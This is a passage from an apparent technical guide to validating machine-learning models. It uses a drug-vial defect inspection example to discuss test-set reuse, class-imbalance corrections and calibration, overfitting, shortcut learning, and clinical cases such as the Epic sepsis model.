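The size of the test set is another reason for caution. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning usually have at least 10,000 cases, and that the chance error of a result shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Here only the defective vials count toward that number, however many good ones the test set contains. With 10,000 defective vials, the best of the twenty models would seem to catch about 98.3 percent instead of 99.1.

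*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set does less harm when a model has to choose among many classes, and the vial model has only two. Kaggle competitors also work under stricter conditions than most company developers, because an impartial organiser keeps the test set and competitors cannot study it. A contest's public and final test sets come from the same source, so their results would still agree if both contained near-duplicates of the training data.

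Choosing a model's settings by their score on tuning data does not always do harm, even outside competitions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harmful effect from this kind of selection in about 60 percent of runs. That is reassuring for a low-stakes use such as film recommendation, but a team making a safety claim would want to know whether its own run was among the other 40 percent.

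### Sealed test sets and limited answers

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Someone outside the development team should control access to the data. An auditor can tell how many attempts came before a reported pass if a log records every use of the data, with the model version, the date, the people involved and what they learned from the result.

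If the first model fails, the safest course is to collect fresh vials. These have to come from a method that does not depend on the model, such as careful inspection of a random sample from the line. The reject bin collects about 98 defective vials a day, but if the current model filled it, it contains only defects that this model can catch. Retesting the same model on those vials would show a sensitivity of 100 percent.

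When fresh vials are too scarce, the team can plan for several attempts on the same set and make each one stricter. The keeper of the test set reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops testing at the first pass. The table shows how much stricter the attempts must be for a claim of more than 98 percent sensitivity, with 500 defective vials and an overall risk of at most 5 percent that an inadequate model passes.

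| Planned attempts | Misses allowed per attempt | Chance that a model with 99% sensitivity passes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 3 | 26% |
| 20 | 1 | 4% |

This works because a "fail" gives the developers little information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general version of this argument. If k yes-or-no answers can describe everything the developers have learned from the test set, there are at most 2 to the power k possible histories, and the risk of a false result grows by at most that factor. When every earlier answer was "fail", there is only one possible history, so five attempts multiply the risk by at most five. If the keeper also revealed the number of misses, for example from 0 to 29, there would be 30 possible histories after one attempt and 900 after two.

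Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can consult many times through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The developers submit a model, and the program measures its performance on both the training data and the hidden test data.
2. If the two results are close, the program only confirms that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has overfitted, and the program returns a figure with random noise added.

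The noise hides the influence of individual test cases, so developers cannot gradually fit their models to them. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as developers do not overfit too often.

The method is elegant but fits the vial line badly. A large network may score almost 100 percent on its training data, so its training and test results would often differ, and each difference uses up part of the limit. The noise is also a problem, because the difference between 97 and 98 percent sensitivity is only five vials in 500, and chance alone already moves the count by about three. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the test data, so it would not cover a new supplier's glass. For a few hundred defective vials, the plain pass-or-fail rule is probably better.

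### The draft rules in Annex 22

Draft Annex 22 would require drug makers to take several of these precautions. The wording reproduced by the vendor CIMCON Software lets a manufacturer collect the test data after training and tuning, or set them aside from a larger pool before training starts. If the manufacturer splits a pool, the people who develop and train the model must never have had access to the test data. Digital Journal lists further rules on physical objects and staff, and QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* describes what the records should contain.

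| Subject | Draft requirement | Likely cost for a small team |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Restrict and log access, and keep no copies elsewhere | Low: a protected folder and an outside keeper |
| Records | Note who used the test data, when and how often | Low, if the system does it automatically |
| Physical objects | Do not train on objects used for testing | High for rare defects, which the team must find twice |
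| Staff | People who have seen the test data may train the same model only alongside a colleague who has not | High: it takes two people, and one of them must have stayed away from the test data |

Requiring new physical objects is worth the effort, because new photographs of old vials would otherwise count as new data. All 472 defective vials used to test the eight defect types would have to be vials the team never used in training. If one type makes up only 1 percent of defects, finding the 59 vials needed for that type takes about two months of production.

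The pairing rule is less convincing. A colleague can stop a developer from opening the test folder, but can hardly tell whether the developer's suggestion to add pictures of neck cracks comes from experience or from remembering the test images. If a company has only two developers and both have seen the data, the rule also leaves nobody to do the work. Collecting the test vials only after the model is final avoids this problem for the first test, and a small company can have its quality department collect and label them.

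An outside body could also hold the test data. ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a platform that does this for health applications. Developers submit a trained model, and the platform runs it on undisclosed test data. A shared set of vials would save small manufacturers some work, but each manufacturer would still need to test with its own glass, lamps and camera.

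Even with these arrangements, the developers learn most from a failed test by looking at the vials that the model missed, and they then need new vials for the next test. A member of the quality department could instead look at the missed vials and report only that most had cracks in the neck. That would tell the developers what to work on while revealing much less about the individual images, but the results of another test on the same vials would still be somewhat too favourable.

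## Correcting class imbalance in training

If the quality department reports that most of the missed vials had cracks in the neck, the developers can start by counting the neck cracks in their training data. Suppose the data consists of 50,000 images taken straight from the line. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about 50 images show a defective vial. If the eight defect types are equally common, only about six show a neck crack, too few for a network to learn how such cracks vary with the glass and the lighting.

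Ordinary cross-entropy loss does little to correct class imbalance. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, a model that gives every vial a defect score of 0.001 has an average loss of about 0.008, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every vial 0.5. Training can therefore remove nearly all of the loss before the model has learned anything about what defects look like.

### Too few examples or the wrong threshold

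A threshold that is too high can also make a model miss defects it has learned to recognise. Suppose the vial model's scores are correct probabilities and follow the two bell curves described earlier. It catches 98 percent of the defects at a threshold of about 0.002, but only about 73 percent at the common default of 0.5. A team that looked only at the second figure might spend months collecting images when it only needed to lower the threshold.

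To tell the two problems apart, the developers can lower the threshold on the tuning data. If the model then catches the missed cracks without rejecting too many good vials, the threshold was the problem. If the missed cracks score no higher than ordinary good vials, no threshold will separate them.

The developers can then train the model again with only half of the defective images. If the results get clearly worse, more images will probably help. If they hardly change, the cause may be wrong labels or a lamp reflection that hides the crack from the camera.

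### Collecting more cases and moving the threshold

Collecting more rare cases is the best remedy for a shortage of examples, because it adds new information about real defects. The National Academies committee wants developers to specify the data they need and then collect it, often in several rounds, instead of assuming it already exists. On the vial line, inspectors could spend a few months setting aside every vial they find with a cracked neck, not only those in the reject bin. The team could also crack vials on purpose, but if the model does much better on these than on naturally cracked vials, the deliberate cracks are too different from natural ones to stand in for them.

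Moving the threshold requires no retraining and doesn't change the model's probabilities. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues compared this with rebalancing the training data so that both classes are equally common, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They fitted logistic regression models to four fifths of the records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20 percent of them malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model without rebalancing had a sensitivity of 31 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as rebalancing and keeping 0.5. Either way, sensitivity was around 70 to 75 percent and specificity around 75 to 78 percent.

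### Weighting the loss and resampling

If the team cannot get enough defective vials, it can make the ones it has count for more. In a weighted loss, each image has a weight w that depends on its class:

weighted loss = −(1/n) × sum over all n images of w × ln(score for the right class)

A common choice of weight for each image is w = n / (2 × number of images in its class), where n is the total number of images. This gives both classes the same total weight. With 50 defective vials among 50,000, each defective vial has a weight of 500 and each good one a weight of about 0.5.

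Weighting changes what the scores mean. Take a group of images that look alike to the model, a share q of them defective. If a defective vial counts w times as much as a good one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the group a score of

w × q / (w × q + 1 − q)

With q = 0.001 and w = 999, this is 0.5, so the model now gives these vials a score of 0.5 even though only one in a thousand of them is defective.

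Weights this large can make training unstable. Training usually uses small batches, and 77 percent of batches of 256 images would contain no defective vial. When one appears, it counts about four times as much as the other 255 images together. Jumps in the loss from batch to batch are a sign of this instability. A good vial wrongly labeled "defective" would also count 999 times as much as it should.

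Oversampling repeats images from the rare class until the classes are equal in size. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) treat it as equivalent to training with a loss that gives more weight to errors on the rare class. Oversampling has the practical advantage that every batch can contain both classes, but the network trains repeatedly on the same 50 defective vials and may memorise them.

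Undersampling discards images from the common class instead. To match 50 defective vials, the team keeps 50 good ones and discards the other 49,900. If 1 percent of good vials have a harmless air bubble, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 kept has one, and the model may then reject bubbles as defects. A higher false alarm rate on the discarded good vials is a sign of this problem.

### Synthetic cases

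SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones. It works on measurements. Suppose the team describes each crack by its length and its contrast with the glass:

1. Take a defective vial with a crack 2.0 mm long and a contrast of 0.30.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other defective vials, usually five, and pick one, say with a length of 3.0 mm and a contrast of 0.50.
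3. Subtract the first vial's values from the neighbour's, which gives 1.0 mm and 0.20.
4. Multiply both differences by the same random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and add the results to the first vial's values. The synthetic crack is 2.4 mm long and has a contrast of 0.38.

This is plausible for cracks of the same kind. The method works badly on raw pixels, because blending a photograph of a crack on the left with one of a crack on the right gives an image of a vial with two faint cracks. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method can also produce impossible combinations of medical measurements.

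A very large improvement after correcting class imbalance is a warning sign. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* describes a model that predicts whether stone fragments will pile up and block the ureter in children treated with shock waves for urinary stones. In repeated tests on parts of the 685 training cases, the ROC area was 0.892 with the original data and between 0.992 and 0.995 with SMOTE and its variants. The paper calls the higher figures inflated and a possible sign of overfitting. Leakage can also cause such a jump if a team creates the synthetic cases before splitting the data.

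Developers can also generate whole images. The National Academies committee mentions simulation and generative models, such as diffusion models, which build an image from random noise. For the vial line, a program could draw cracks anywhere on the neck in photographs of good vials. Engineers who know how glass breaks can choose what the program varies, whereas a generative model trained on only six neck cracks is unlikely to produce very different ones. With either method, the vial model may learn to detect traces left by the software. It will then do well on generated cracks and badly on real ones, so the team has to judge the method by real defects in the tuning data. The committee doesn't report how much generated images help.

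### What a score of 0.9 means after rebalancing

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of defective and good vials gives an image a score of 0.9. If the model is well calibrated to its training data, 90 percent of the training images with this score showed defective vials. For example, 90 out of 1,000 defective vials and 10 out of 1,000 good ones might have received this score.

On the line, the same proportions apply to very different totals. Each day, 9 percent of the 100 defective vials get this score, or 9 vials, as do 1 percent of the 99,900 good ones, or 999. A vial that scores 0.9 therefore has a 9 in 1,008 chance of being defective, which is about 0.9 percent.

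The general rule is easiest to derive with odds, the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect. By Bayes' rule,

odds given the image = odds before seeing the image × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such an image comes from a defective vial than from a good one. When the classes are equal in training, the odds before seeing the image are 1, so a score of 0.9 implies a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. On the line the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 9 gives 0.009, or again about 0.9 percent. For a score s and any share of defects in the training data, the corrected probability is

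p = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where a is the prevalence on the line divided by the share of defects in the training data, and b is the same ratio for good vials. The formula also corrects a model whose training data contain extra defects because the team went out and collected them.

| Score from a model trained on equal classes | Probability at 1 defect in 1,000 | Probability at 2 defects in 1,000 |
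|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 67% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of the vials, but it matters when somebody uses the score as a probability, for instance to set a threshold from costs. The earlier cost-based threshold of about 0.2 percent corresponds to a score of about 0.67 on the rebalanced model. A team that leaves the threshold at 0.5 is in effect setting the cost of a miss at 999 wasted vials, or about $20,000 instead of $10,000, perhaps without realizing it.

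Buda and colleagues also adjust scores by class frequency, but in the opposite direction. They train on imbalanced data and divide the output for each class by that class's share of the training data. The result is what the model would give if all classes were equally common, as they were in the test sets. On the vial line, this would turn a correct probability of 0.9 percent into 90 percent.

The formula assumes that rebalancing changes how common each class is but not what the cases in a class look like. SMOTE changes both. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) applied the formula to models trained with SMOTE and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. The error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it.

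Recalibration on data the model had not trained on did work. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from the scores to the observed frequencies, reduced the error to 0.026. Platt scaling fits a smoother curve with only two parameters, so it needs little data. Liu set aside 30 percent of the training data for recalibration; the same share here would take 15 of the 50 defective vials. The recalibration data must also have the same mix of vials as the line, or be weighted to match it.

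### Evidence from clinical models

Developers usually rebalance in the hope that the model will rank cases better. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this in simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and prevalence, drawing 2,000 training sets for each. They compared no rebalancing with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The median area under the ROC curve was never lower without rebalancing than with it. At a prevalence of 1 percent, all three methods typically made the model overstate the odds by a factor of 90 or more, which is about what the formula predicts (99).

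That study covered only logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) combined six learning methods with four forms of rebalancing and a control, giving 30 models in each of 18 simulated scenarios. Rebalanced models again overestimated the risk. Recalibration removed the average error, but it only shifted the scores up or down, so it did not correct scores that were too extreme or too moderate.

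Rebalancing can improve ranking for some methods. At a prevalence of 2 percent, every form of rebalancing improved the ranking for two of the six methods, support vector machines and random forests. Rebalancing made the ranking worse for three others.

In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data and tested it in simulations and on records from a large stroke trial. The corrected models ranked patients as well as the uncorrected ones and were generally better calibrated. These three studies are not fully independent, because Van Smeden and Van Calster co-wrote all of them.

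Andersen and colleagues are a separate group and used real data, ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and prevalences from about 2 to 35 percent. The typical change in ROC area was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which means less accurate probabilities. (They also report that oversampling and undersampling each lowered the precision-recall area by 0.1, but no model in their results lost that much under either method. Most lost about 0.01, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

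The one clear gain in their study came from a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91. With so much data, even the rare class had tens of thousands of cases, so discarding most of the common class lost little information. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

Liu is more favourable to SMOTE. Averaged over five datasets and two methods based on decision trees, SMOTE raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.850 to 0.867 and the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061. But four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 common cases for every rare one, so rebalancing could do little to distort calibration. In the fifth, where the ratio was 70 to 1, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395.

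Liu attributes most of that increase to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But undersampling also draws a balanced random sample, so the control cannot separate the effects of the small sample and the changed prevalence. Liu also recommends class weighting because it barely affected calibration. That may hold for these tree methods, but a neural network that minimises the weighted loss will have distorted scores, as the formula for w shows.

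### Evidence from image recognition

The results for oversampling are more encouraging in image networks, such as the vial model. Buda and colleagues took three standard image collections, removed images to create imbalance, and trained more than 20,000 networks. On handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, oversampling gave the highest ROC area in almost every setting and never did much harm. With digits at an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, the same as on the vial line, complete oversampling did better than any partial version. Undersampling often did worse than leaving the imbalance uncorrected.

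Oversampling's advantage disappeared on ImageNet, the largest of the three collections, with 1,000 classes. With 900 rare classes and an imbalance of 100 to 1, three networks trained without rebalancing had ROC areas of 90.1 to 90.7 percent, while three trained with oversampling had 88.2 to 88.4 percent. Buda and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, although all three oversampled networks did worse than all three without rebalancing. They also had not adjusted the training settings for the much smaller imbalanced dataset.

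For the colour photographs, Buda and colleagues trained eight networks with each method and kept the one with the best score on the test set. This makes the scores too high, but the comparison between methods is probably fair because they all had the same advantage.

The clinical and image results can both be right. Clinical models usually start from measurements doctors already know are relevant, such as age or tumour size, and need only learn how to combine them. An image network also has to learn what to measure, and it may see too few images of the rare class to learn this. But the size of the benefit on a real production line is hard to predict from digits and small photographs. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, the plan for a review of studies from 2009 to 2024, proposes to analyse whether the effect depends on the imbalance, the sample size and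 the type of model. The review covers only medicine.

For a risk model based on a few measurements, the evidence favours training on the original data and adjusting the decision threshold. The vial team also has reason to try oversampling. It can train one model with oversampling and one without, then compare their sensitivity on the tuning data at the same false alarm rate. If the oversampled model catches more defects, the team can keep it and correct its scores. If both catch the same number, the model without oversampling is simpler and its scores need less correction.

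### Imbalance inside a class

A class can have too few examples of one kind even when the class totals are equal. Suppose the team trains on images of 1,000 defective vials and 1,000 good ones. If badly seated stoppers make up 1 percent of the defects, only ten images show one. Oversampling the whole defective class would not help, because it would multiply the images of cracks by the same factor as those of stoppers.

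A collection with equal numbers of skin cancers and harmless moles may likewise contain hardly any cancers on dark skin. If almost all of its pictures of dark skin show harmless moles, the model may learn to treat dark skin as a sign that a mole is harmless. On the vial line, a model could learn that greenish glass means a good vial if the team had collected few defective vials from the supplier of that glass. Developers therefore need to count the training images in each combination of class and subgroup.

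The team can then weight each defect type separately. With eight types, weighting each image by 1,000 / (8 × the number of images of its type) gives all types equal influence. Each stopper image would have a weight of 12.5, and each image of a type with 400 examples would have a weight of about 0.3. This may reduce sensitivity to the common types, so the team has to check every type after the change, not only the one it wanted to improve.

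If nobody has recorded the defect types, cluster-based oversampling is an alternative. Buda and colleagues described this method but did not test it. A program sorts the images into groups of similar ones, then oversamples each group separately. The groups may reflect lighting instead of defect type, so an inspector should look at a few images from each.

SMOTE is risky when a defect type has fewer than six examples, because the five nearest neighbours of each example must then include other types. The method may interpolate between a loose stopper and a cracked neck, for instance.

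Weighting the defect types differently also changes the mix within the defective class, so the prevalence formula no longer gives correct probabilities. An image that only a badly seated stopper could produce gets odds 12.5 times too high even after the correction. The team can recalibrate on tuning data weighted to match the production line, but a type with ten training images may have only two or three in the tuning data, too few to recalibrate its scores or even to tell whether the extra weight helped. For the rarest types, the team still has to find more vials with the defect.

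## Detecting and reducing overfitting

A model that has overfitted to ten images of vials with badly seated stoppers detects the defect in those ten images but misses it in many new ones. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how both errors change as the training data grow. To draw one, the team trains the same kind of model on 100, 400 and 1,600 defective vials and tests each version on the same tuning data. Here are invented miss rates for a large and a small network, each with a threshold that rejects 1 percent of good vials:

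| Defective vials in training | Large network, training data | Large network, new vials | Small network, training data | Small network, new vials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| 400 | 0% | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 11% |

With 400 vials, the large network has a gap of 11 percentage points. Each fourfold increase in data cuts its misses on new vials by almost half, so collecting more defective vials will probably reduce them further. The small network underfits instead. With 1,600 vials its gap is only one point, but it misses a tenth of the defective vials even in its training data. More vials would hardly help, because the network is too simple to separate faint cracks from scratches.

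A small gap is therefore not a goal in itself, because at 1,600 vials the large network has the wider gap but misses about half as many new defective vials as the small one. Small changes in the curve also mean little. If the tuning data contain 200 defective vials, a miss rate of 6 percent is 12 vials, and that count varies by three or four through chance alone.

### Why a perfect training score proves little

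As a neural network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example, then falls as the network grows further, although the training error stays at zero. Statisticians long treated a perfect training score as a sign of overfitting, because they expected the error on new data to rise once a model was large enough to fit the noise in its training data.

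A small calculation shows how it can happen. Let x and y both really be 1, so that two measurements should give x + y = 2 and x + 1.01y = 2.01. A slight error turns the second result into 2.1. Two parameters can only just fit both measurements, and the one exact fit is x = −8 and y = 10, which is badly wrong. Now add a third parameter, z, to the second equation:

x + 1.01y + z = 2.1

Infinitely many combinations of x, y and z now fit both measurements exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares is about x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0.09, so the extra parameter absorbs the error and the other two are almost right. In simple models like this one, standard training that starts from zero finds the smallest solution. Something similar seems to happen in large networks, though the theory for them is less settled.

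The zeros in the large network's training column are thus no reason to reject it. What counts is its performance on new vials.

### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

Measuring that performance takes defective vials that the developers would like to train on. With cross-validation, they can use each vial for both purposes. Suppose they have 400 defective vials outside the sealed test set:

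1. They divide the vials into five parts, called folds, with 80 defective vials in each. All vials from one batch or machine fault go into the same fold, to prevent leakage.
2. They train a model on four folds and count its misses in the fifth.
3. They repeat this with each of the other folds in turn, which produces five models.
4. They add up the misses.

If there are 24 misses among the 400 vials, the estimated sensitivity is 94 percent. The chance error is about 1.2 percentage points if the vials are independent, compared with about 2.7 for a single split with 80 test vials. If one fold accounts for 13 of the 24 misses, it probably contains a kind of defect that the others lack.

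The 94 percent is an estimate of how well the training procedure works with 320 defective vials to train on. The developers usually train the final model on all 400, which produces a sixth, untested model. It will probably be slightly better than the other five, but it still has to pass the test on the sealed vials.

If the developers also use the five folds to choose among ten settings, the winner's score is too optimistic, for the same reason as a score on tuning data. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the choice inside each round:

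1. The developers set one of the five folds aside.
2. Within the other four, they run an ordinary four-fold cross-validation for each of the ten settings and pick the best.
3. They train a model with that setting on all four folds and test it on the fold they set aside.
4. They do the same for each of the other folds and combine the five results.

Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole training procedure, including the choice of settings. If each of five outer rounds tests ten settings on four inner folds and then retrains once with the best setting, it takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 training runs, or more than 25 days on one computer at three hours per run. The five rounds may also each pick a different setting, which would suggest that there are too few data to tell the settings apart.

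### Controls and what they cost

A common control is to penalise large parameters, or weights, during training:

penalised loss = average loss + λ × sum of all squared weights

If two patterns in the image always appear together, the model can put a weight of 10 on one, which adds 100λ to the penalty, or 5 on each, which adds only 50λ. The penalty therefore favours spreading the weight over several patterns, so a chance feature of a few training images has less influence. The developers choose λ on tuning data. If it is too large, all the weights shrink and faint cracks get almost the same scores as good glass.

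Early stopping requires the least computation. After each pass through the training images, the program measures the loss on the tuning data, and stops training when the loss has not improved for a few passes. If the losses are 0.20, 0.12, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13, it stops after the sixth pass and keeps the parameters from the third. On the vial line, good vials dominate an unweighted loss, so the program may stop before the model has learned to detect the rarer defects. The developers can avoid this by also monitoring sensitivity.

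Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that should not change the answer, such as shifting them slightly or varying the brightness. It takes little effort, but someone has to check that the labels remain correct. If the program darkens an image until a hairline crack disappears, the image is still labelled "defective", and the model may learn to reject dark images of good vials. Augmentation also shows the model only altered views of the cracks already in the training set.

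The developers can also choose a simpler model, at the risk of underfitting, or average the scores of several models in an ensemble. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from model to model. If the errors of m models have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/m times that of one model. For five models with a correlation of 0.6, that is 68 percent. Adding more models would never bring it below 60 percent. Five models also need five times the computing of one, in the time a vial takes to pass the camera.

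All of these controls help keep a model from relying on patterns that fail on the tuning data, but they are much less effective against a pattern that holds in every image the team has collected.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the collected data for a reason that will not hold once the model is in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) mentions a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink also predicted cancer in the test images, so relying on it raised the model's score on an ordinary test.

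The best-known study of a hospital shortcut is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the chest X-ray model from the earlier example of patient leakage, but kept each patient's images in the same data split and used a weight penalty and early stopping. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

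A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. In a separate experiment, a network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each of the two. The metal letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right were among the details that influenced its decisions.

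Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 probably reflects an inflated starting figure rather than a loss of skill in a new hospital. Mixing images from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates produced the 0.931. The same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either original hospital. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

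To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall share of pneumonia was the same in every group, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The model did better on the internal test when prevalence differed roughly tenfold between the hospitals than when it was equal, but this improvement did not carry over to the Indiana data.

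A drug company could easily create the same problem by pooling images from two factories. If factory A supplies 80 percent of the defective vials and 20 percent of the good ones, a rule that calls every vial from factory A defective has an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. The team should therefore report results for each factory separately and compare the pooled result with that rule's.

### Testing for a shortcut

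An external test, on data from a source not used in development, exposes many shortcuts but not all. Many developers of models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays took images with the disease from one collection and images without it from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that external data can contain the same shortcuts. Similarly, if both factories photograph suspect vials at a re-inspection station with a brighter lamp, a model that has learned to detect the lamp will pass the test at either factory.

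Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can test for it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used three kinds of test set. In the first, the shortcut was equally common in every class, so it no longer predicted the answer. The second did not contain the shortcut, and the third came from a different source. To build the first kind for the lamp, the team would photograph half of the defective vials and half of the good ones at the re-inspection station.

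A drop in performance on such images does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. The study's comparison model, trained on clean images, also did clearly worse when the artificial marks appeared, presumably because the marks interfered with its predictions. The team needs a comparison model of this kind to see how much of the drop comes from the shortcut.

Once the team knows about a shortcut, it can remove the correlation from the training data by photographing all vials under the same lamp. The National Academies committee considers this workable only for correlations that people anticipate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists several possible sources of shortcuts in medicine, including scanner artefacts, differences in image resolution and patients' demographic traits. Some methods learn only causal relations, but they often need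 controlled interventions in the data. The committee considers how to prevent and detect shortcuts in practice an open research problem.

Overfitting to background details is easier to prevent in a factory than in a hospital, where no one can damage a patient's lungs to get a matched pair of images. An engineer can photograph a good vial, crack it, and photograph it again in the same position under the same lamp. The crack is then almost the only difference between the two images, so no background detail can predict the label.

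### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models trained the same way can have the same test score but rely on different shortcuts. A number called the random seed determines a model's random starting parameters and, usually, the order of the training images. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in this seed.

Fifty networks trained on ImageNet averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Networks that did slightly better on the ordinary test were not reliably better on the pixelated images, so the ordinary score did not help in choosing between them.

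Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in their results on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the models were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar types of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth. The study tested only one new type of camera, so it cannot show how large such differences usually are.

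D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This problem is separate from a misleading dataset. If the ink or the hospital marker were the whole explanation, models trained on the same images would share the same weakness. Here the images don't determine which signs the model should use, so the signs it learns depend on the random seed.

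On the vial line, a model retrained with a new seed may therefore behave differently in dim light even if its sensitivity is again 98 percent. The team could train ten models with different seeds and test each on dim images. If the share of defects caught ranges from 90 to 97 percent across the models, the training data do not determine how a model handles dim light, and adding dim images should help. If the team instead picks the best of the ten, the dim images become tuning data.

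Some of these tests need no labels. The team can photograph a vial, turn the camera's lamp down slightly and photograph it again. If the model's decision changes, that is a warning whether or not the vial is defective, since the vial has not changed. Disagreement between models can also be a warning. Pairs of the ImageNet networks gave different answers on about 25 percent of ordinary images and on 51 percent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But models that share a shortcut will agree even when they are wrong.

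### The Epic sepsis model

The medical software company Epic Systems developed a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at an early stage. It used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was a logistic regression with a weight penalty, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A model this simple, developed on this much data, should have little room to overfit in the narrow sense.

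*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

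Much of the gap may come from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The study therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the new hospital and how much from the new definition. Either way, the Michigan figure is more relevant to a doctor who wants an early warning.

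Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases and would not have changed the ROC area. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports ROC areas from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of this first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees and adjustable to each hospital's own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version is more complex than the first but did better at every site, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

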